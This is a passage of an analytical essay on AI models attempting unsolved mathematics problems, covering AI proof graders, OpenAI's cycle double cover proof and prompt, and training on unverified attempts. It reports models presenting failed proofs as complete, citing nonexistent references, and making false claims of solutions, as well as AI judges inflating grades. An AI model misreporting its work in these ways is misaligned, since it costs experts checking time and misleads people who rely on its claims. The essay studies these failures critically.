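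AI judges also tend to be generous. In *QEDBench* (2026), which compares AI and human grades for university-level proofs, several models gave higher marks than the human graders. Of those named, Llama 4 Maverick inflated marks the most, by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The grading instructions can matter as much as the judge. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies that treat the same gap differently. Under the policy for olympiad solutions, a missing argument is a substantial error if it is needed and not routine. Under the policy for research-level proofs, the same omission is minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, and there is no verified reason why the route fails. A proof that skips its hardest step could therefore fail under the olympiad policy and pass under the research policy. The research policy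 is closer to how experts read one another's work, but it seems risky for AI proofs, which often go wrong at that step.

A panel's vote can include a judge that never read the proof. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed that it had resolved a problem with the exact value 3/5 and that a known bound of 2/3 could be improved. Both claims were false, and the Gemini and GPT judges rejected the proof for good reasons. The Claude judge returned only a technical error, but the software recorded it as a third rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. The proof deserved to be rejected, but the same fault could cause a correct proof to be rejected too.

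### UQ's validators and the people who check after them

AI judges are most useful for deciding which answers are worth a specialist's time. Nie and colleagues built UQ on this idea in 2025. Their AI judges, which they call validators, screen answers to 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, and people then check the answers that pass. The standard validator has three stages:

1. A model reads only the answer, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the real question. This can expose an altered question.
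2. It looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The validator repeats each stage three times, and an answer has to pass every time.

To measure how well this works, Nie and colleagues tried several versions on 500 answers to exam questions with known solutions. The most reliable version required two models to approve an answer. The published percentages imply that it accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected the other 49 right answers. Its accuracy was 85 percent, lower than the 87 percent a validator would have scored by rejecting everything, since only 65 of the 500 answers were right. Making a validator stricter did not reliably help. When they increased the number of repetitions from three to five, the share of accepted answers that were right fell from 31 to 26 percent.

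An answer that a validator accepts is less likely to be right when correct answers are rarer, as they are with open problems. The two-model version accepted about a quarter of the right answers and 5.5 percent of the wrong ones. If 10 out of 1,000 answers were right, it would accept two or three of them and about 55 wrong ones, so only about 4 percent of the accepted answers would be right.

The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3-pro, passed the validator on 15 percent of the real questions. Across all models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. When the paper appeared, human reviewers had checked 91 of these and found correct answers to only 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the validator had not detected.

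Screening reduced the work from 500 questions to 144, but it also discarded an unknown number of right answers. The remaining checks depend on volunteers who know subjects as varied as algebra and old computers. The leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page, which now includes models added after the paper, still shows 10 solved questions. GPT-5 has the highest pass rate, with 88 answers accepted by the validator, but people have confirmed none of them. o3-pro has 75 accepted and four confirmed. The site marks the human counts as partial, so GPT-5's zero may only mean that few people have read its answers.

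## When to ask for a full attempt, and how to get one

Someone has to check every solution a model announces, so anyone with an open problem has to decide whether an attempt is worth asking for. A false proof can take up a lot of a specialist's time, while a refusal takes up almost none of the reader's. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers of First Proof, told Nature that models can produce "something that looks pretty convincing, and it takes a lot of time" to find out whether it contains a mistake. Williams added that some journal editors have horror stories. *Gödel Test* (2025) tested only GPT-5 on its simple new conjectures because checking the proofs took so much labour.

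Some problems are easier than people think. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so the reputation can keep the problem unsolved. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a possible example, Erdős problem 1196. Prominent mathematicians had failed to solve it, but an amateur named Price got a proof from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, apparently by a method new to problems of this kind. Price would not have got this proof if the model had declined to try.

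### Weighing a solution against the cost of checking

The choice depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that an attempt solves the problem, and q the share of failed attempts that the model presents as solutions. Let V be the value of a solution and C the cost of checking one claim. If the check is always right, and replies that admit failure cost nothing to read, then:

expected value of an attempt = pV − [p + (1 − p)q]C

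The term in square brackets is the chance that the reply contains a claimed solution, correct or not. The table uses invented numbers, with p = 0.05, V = 100 and C = 5, to compare a model that often bluffs with one that rarely does.

| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True claims per 100 attempts | 5 | 5 |
| False claims per 100 attempts | 57 | 9.5 |
| Share of claims that are true | 8% | 34% |
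| Expected value per attempt | 1.9 | 4.3 |

The two models solve the same number of problems, but the honest one is more than twice as valuable to the person asking. It also makes harder problems worth trying, because with q = 0.1 an attempt is worthwhile once p exceeds about 0.5 percent, compared with about 3.1 percent when q = 0.6.

Put more simply, an attempt is worth asking for if the share of true claims is greater than C/V, which is 5 percent here. That share is easier to estimate from experience than p and q separately. In the second batch of First Proof, for example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented all or nearly all of its five failed proofs as complete, so q was close to 1. But its other five proofs passed, so about half of its claims were true, and an attempt would have been worth asking for if a mathematician wanted those results.

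The formula leaves out the price of the attempt, which can matter more than the work of checking the result. Adamczewski and Bloom's main test spent up to $300 on each of 68 problems and produced two solutions, so each solution cost up to about $10,000. Lean rejected false proofs automatically, so the researchers spent almost no effort on false claims. *OEIS Open* reports that AI resolved 30 percent of its 492 conjectures at $50 per attempt, or about $170 per solution. Most of those conjectures had probably received little attention, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37 percent of them. Bloom, by contrast, chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Because p can differ tenfold between two collections of open problems, the rate for one is not a reliable estimate for the other.

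The rule also assumes that the person who wants the solution does the checking. Someone who sends every claimed proof straight to a journal gets the credit if one is right but leaves the work of checking, C, to the referees. To that person, an attempt always seems worthwhile, however often the model bluffs. This may partly explain the editors' horror stories.

The formula needs two more corrections, which have opposite effects. A false proof that passes the check can mislead everyone who later relies on it, and that harm is far greater than C. An honestly labeled partial result may be worth having even though the formula counts it as a failure.

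### The cycle double cover proof

The best-known success of a demanding prompt is OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. A graph is a set of points joined by edges. A cycle is a loop that passes through no point twice, and a bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. The conjecture says that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. For the graph formed by the corners and edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces are such a list, because every edge borders two faces. A graph with a bridge has no such list because a bridge lies on no cycle.

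Most news reports called the problem 50 years old. Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, cites a 1987 letter from the mathematician Bill Tutte as evidence that it had been open for at least 80. The proof in OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* nevertheless fits on three pages, including the references. It goes roughly as follows:

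1. By a known result, it is enough to consider graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point.
2. By a theorem from the 1970s, each edge can carry a label of three binary digits, never 000, so that the three labels at every point add up to 000. (The addition works digit by digit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0.) The labels at one point might be 100, 010 and 110.
3. The key step is to give each edge a pair of three-digit strings that differ by its label, so that at every point each string appears either twice or not at all. For the labels above, the pairs {000, 100}, {100, 110} and {000, 110} work. The edges whose pairs contain a given string then form separate cycles. Each edge has two strings, so it lies on exactly two of the cycles.
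4. Choosing such pairs at one point is easy, but the two ends of an edge have to agree on its pair. This requirement amounts to a system of linear equations in binary digits.

The system always has a solution. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (2026) explains, in a rewritten version, that a system of this kind is unsolvable only if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. This cannot happen because every edge that contributes to the sum does so twice, once at each end, and two equal binary digits cancel.

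Mathematicians quickly studied the argument, and *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026) presents it with slight changes to make it more accessible. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version that assumes three classical theorems and proves the rest. Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

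Every earlier theorem the proof uses was available by 1985. This supports Sutherland's suspicion that some famous problems have had an easy solution within reach for decades. It does not show how many such problems there are, because a list of successes leaves out the problems that models tried and failed to solve.

### The prompt behind the proof

OpenAI published the full text as *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*. It is about two pages long, and much of it addresses the kinds of response that earlier sections describe.

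The prompt first states the problem exactly, specifying, for example, that two parallel edges form a cycle and that the graph may be disconnected. It then tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists, and lists results that will not count, such as proofs for special classes of graphs, computer checks up to a fixed size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. For this problem, these are the partial results and altered questions that a model is likely to substitute for a full proof.

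The model may run up to 64 agents at once. It should not tell most of them which approach is currently favoured, so that they don't all pursue the same attractive but incomplete idea. If an approach gets stuck on a lemma as hard as the conjecture itself, the model must mark that approach as blocked until there is a new idea. Other agents must try to refute each candidate proof by looking for specific errors, such as an unnoticed assumption that is equivalent to the conjecture.

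The instructions about effort attracted the most attention. OpenAI allowed the model to search the web for standard theorems, but not to look up whether the problem was open or to answer that it was. It also told the model to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". According to The Decoder, the model returned a proof in just under an hour, though 64 agents running in parallel can do a great deal of work in that time.

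The prompt contradicts itself about failure. It tells the model to report the strongest result it has rigorously proved and the exact remaining gap if no complete proof survives the audit. A few lines later, it forbids returning a partial result at all. The second instruction leaves a stuck model no honest way to stop, which could push it towards claiming a proof it does not have.

The order to assume that a proof exists carries a similar risk. The assumption happened to be right here, but if the conjecture had been false, the same order would have steered all 64 agents away from a counterexample. A user who does not know whether a conjecture is true should ask for a proof or a disproof, as Price did.

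Sutherland told Howlett that most of the prompt serves to get the model "to actually put in the effort needed to solve the problem". This seems plausible, but we can't tell from one successful run which instructions mattered, or whether the model would have found the proof without them. Yao and colleagues provide better evidence on persistence. In their study, the agents that quit soonest solved more problems when the software kept restarting them, and Lean caught any false proofs. The First Proof organisers had no such filter when they gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a prompt with a similar ban on returning early, and it produced confident false proofs as well as correct ones. Telling a model not to give up is therefore safest when a reliable check follows.

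### Does the word "open" discourage a model?

Many mathematicians have the impression that labelling a problem as open makes models do worse on it. Howlett writes that in their experience, models cite failed human attempts as a reason not to look for a new proof. Przemek Chojecki, who published a collection of problems called *UnsolvedMath*, has also observed that models do worse on problems labelled open.

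Chojecki's observation is weakly documented and should count as a lead for further research. Problems labelled open are harder on average than other problems, so a model would do worse on them even if the label had no effect.

The two successful prompts also leave it unclear whether to tell the model that a problem is unsolved, because they took opposite approaches. OpenAI named the famous conjecture and told the model not to answer that it was open. Price did not mention that the problem was unsolved, according to the prompt as a commenter quotes it in the online discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Price described the task as a test of how well the model could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", asked for a full proof or disproof, and told the model not to search the internet, after which it reasoned for 80 minutes.

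Researchers could test whether labelling a problem as open affects a model's response without much difficulty. They could use problems solved after the model's training cutoff, since it can't have memorised the solutions. They could present each problem in three ways: with no status, with the true statement that it was open at the model's cutoff, and with a request to try anyway. If the label reduced the solution rate from 30 to 20 percent, they would need roughly 300 independent attempts with each wording to detect the drop reliably. A change in how often the model fails to attempt the problem might be detectable with a smaller sample.

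Until somebody runs such an experiment, a user who only wants an attempt can leave out the label as an easy precaution. This does not help with a problem as famous as Goldbach's conjecture, which any model will recognise. Nahum and colleagues did find that telling a model its effort was pointless made its answers shorter and worse, so it makes sense at least to leave out remarks that the problem is hopeless.

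### A prompt that forbids the answer "open"

Son and colleagues wrote what they call a committed-attempt prompt to get usable training material from models that kept declining. It tells the model to act as a bold research mathematician and produce a complete attempt that reaches a definite conclusion. A confident attempt that turns out to be wrong, it says, is far more valuable than a cautious survey. Seven rules follow:

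| Rule | Response it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Commit to a definite answer. If you don't know it, guess, and then argue for the guess as if it were true. | A vague or hedged reply |
| Never conclude that the answer is open, unknown or beyond current methods. | A declaration that the problem is open, or a refusal |
| Prove something yourself instead of surveying the literature. | A survey or reference listing |
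| Restate the exact problem with all its conditions, and solve that one. | An altered question |
| Label the hardest step "CRUX". Prove it in full or mark it as an unproven assumption. | A gap hidden behind "well known" or "standard result" |
| Count a reduction as progress only if it is as hard or as broad as the original. | Exaggerated progress |
| End with a marked answer and a line that lists what is proved and what is assumed. | A false claim of resolution |

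The first two rules push the model towards claims it cannot support, and the last four are meant to keep the model honest about them. In an invented reply to the odd covering problem, for example, the model begins with "No odd covering system exists" and proves that the least common multiple of the moduli is at least 945. It then labels as an unproven assumption the claim that the overlaps between the classes always leave some integer uncovered, which is the whole conjecture in other words. The reply follows the required format and hides nothing, but it contains no more mathematics than the partial result in the first section.

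Someone who read only the first sentence would wrongly think the problem had been solved, although the last line shows that it remains open. The prompt is therefore unsuitable for finding out whether a problem is open. A user can ask that in a separate conversation, using a fixed template like Zyskind's that makes the model give its judgment first.

To test the prompt, Son and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking answer 500 questions from ResearchMath-14K, each with and without the prompt. Claude Opus 5 then labelled the replies. With the prompt, non-attempts fell from 22 to 0 percent, and replies with at least one fabricated reference fell from 38 to 7 percent.

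These drops are too large to be due to chance, so they show that a prompt can change these two behaviours, at least in a small open-weight model. But the prompt's wording partly guarantees the first result, because it bans every kind of reply that counts as a non-attempt. A model can comply by guessing "yes" and adding a page of weak argument. The test did not count altered questions as non-attempts, so its results don't show whether the fourth rule worked.

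Fabricated references may have fallen because the model became more careful about which papers it cited, or simply because it cited fewer papers when it was instructed in the prompt to prove things itself. Son and colleagues report only the share of replies with a fabricated reference, so we can't tell which explanation is right. They also compared the whole prompt with no prompt, so we don't know whether all seven rules are necessary.

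More importantly, the test did not measure the quality of the additional attempts. AI judges later marked about 4 percent of a sample of training traces as correct, but all of those traces came from the committed-attempt prompt, so there is no comparable rate for the plain prompt. Nobody reported checking whether the lists of proved and assumed steps were accurate.

In the first column of the earlier table, 100 replies contain 5 solutions and 57 false claims. Suppose 22 of the remaining replies are non-attempts, and the prompt turns them all into attempts. If the new attempts produce solutions and false claims at the same rates as the other 78, the expected value per reply under the decision rule rises from 1.9 to about 2.4. If they produce no solutions, but make false claims as often as the other failed attempts, it falls to about 1.0. The non-attempt rate is zero in both cases, so it doesn't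 show which one occurred.

Son and colleagues wanted training data, and for that purpose a wrong attempt may still be useful. A mathematician who has to check the reply has different interests and could keep the rules about the exact problem and the hardest step while allowing the model to fail. For the odd covering problem, the prompt might read:

> Is there a finite set of residue classes, with distinct odd moduli all greater than 1, that together contain every integer? Try to fully prove or disprove that such a set exists. Do not stop because you recognise the problem. Before you begin, restate it with every condition. Say which step of your argument is hardest and whether you have proved it. If you do not settle the question, end with the strongest statement you have proved and what is still missing.

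This wording is meant to produce a low q as well as a serious attempt. It combines ideas from both published prompts, but no study has tested it.

### Training on attempts that nobody has verified

Unlike a prompt, which affects one conversation, training can change how a model responds to every question. Son and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate text written by "teacher" models. An early run on unfiltered replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ruined the student, Qwen3-4B, so they generated 220,000 new traces, all with the committed-attempt prompt, and filtered them before training.

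They filtered the traces by removing the longest ones and applying their three lists of phrases, then took a random sample of 77,000 from the rest. The exact rule for the phrases is unclear. In their study of eight models, 94 percent of traces on these problems contained a phrase from the "assume" list. If the new traces were similar, removing every match would have left only about 13,000, so the filter must have been more lenient or the prompt must have changed the wording a great deal. Some fabricated references probably remained, since phrase lists cannot detect them.

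They trained three small models on the 77,000 traces and, for comparison, on two existing collections of mathematics traces, DASD and Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4. Each collection contained about 0.9 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The models then took five tests, two at olympiad level and three at graduate or research level. Training on ResearchMath raised the average score by 4.0 points, compared with 3.8 for DASD and almost nothing for Nemotron.

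Taken together, the five tests therefore give ResearchMath practically no advantage over DASD. The difference lies in where each collection helped:

| Student model | ResearchMath, olympiad | DASD, olympiad | ResearchMath, research level | DASD, research level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | +9.9 | +10.1 | +1.9 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.5 | +4.8 | +1.7 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +12.2 | +13.6 | +2.5 | +1.5 |

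In all three models, DASD gave better results on olympiad problems and ResearchMath gave better results on research-level problems, as expected if a model learns most from material like the test. The research-level gains are small in absolute terms. Qwen3-4B, for example, rose from 8.8 to 10.6 out of 100, and its average over all five tests hardly changed.

The two collections also seem to complement each other. Son and colleagues compared a mixture of ResearchMath and DASD with an equal amount of DASD alone, and the mixture was better in all four groups of tests. The largest gain was 5.7 points on QEDBench, which asks for proofs. But an AI judge graded those proofs, and the set they describe has only 48 problems. A model that has learned to write complete and confident arguments might score higher with such a judge without proving more.

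The comparison collections show that the gains did not come merely from extra training on mathematics. They cannot show that failed attempts at open problems caused the gains, because DASD and Nemotron differ from ResearchMath in several ways, including their teachers and the level of their problems. More informative controls would be a set of correct solutions to solved research-level problems, and the same ResearchMath traces without those that look correct. If about 4 percent of the 77,000 traces are correct, they include some 3,000 good examples, which Son and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the gains.

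Son and colleagues suggest that the variety of the reasoning may help. They converted the traces into lists of numbers that represent their content, then calculated a score that can be read as an effective number of distinct items. ResearchMath scored 139, DASD 117 and Nemotron 101. They think broader subject coverage may partly explain ResearchMath's higher score, but its questions were the least varied of the three sets by the same measure. They warn that a high score does not mean the traces contain different mathematical strategies, and no experiment varied the diversity while keeping everything else the same.

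The effect of filtering is uncertain too. The failed early run and the successful later ones differed in more than the prompt and the filter, and there was only one failed run. Son and colleagues suspect that non-attempts and fabricated references contributed to the failure. To confirm this, they would have to train the same student in the same way on unfiltered traces, preferably more than once.

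Each model in the main experiment was trained only once on each collection, with a single random seed. The seed determines chance details such as the order of the examples, and another seed can give a noticeably different model. The reported margins of error come from testing the same trained model three times, so they do not include this variation.

A smaller experiment helps fill the gap. It used 5,000 traces and three seeds and, to save compute, adjusted only a small set of added weights. ResearchMath raised the scores of three Qwen3 base models by 9.2 points on average. Judging from the published scores, DASD raised them by about 7.8, so most of the improvement came from training on reasoning traces of either kind. ResearchMath did better in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, the DASD result had a standard deviation of 14.2 points across seeds, so a single run can be unreliable.

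All of these tests use questions with known answers, and most accept a short final result such as an integer, so none measures what the student models do with an open problem. Their training examples almost never end with "this is open", because the system prompt forbade it. Son and colleagues list the problem, the reasoning and the answer as the training text, and do not mention the system prompt. If they left it out, the students learned to commit to an answer without being told to. Such a model might make more full attempts, but it might also claim more false solutions and invent confident answers to questions that have none.

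This can be tested with existing materials. The same researchers tested their students on Soohak but left out its 99 flawed questions. They could run each student on those questions, along with a set of open problems and solved ones of similar difficulty, before and after training. The share of failed attempts that the student presents as solutions would be an estimate of q, and comparing the two estimates would show whether the extra points came with more false claims.
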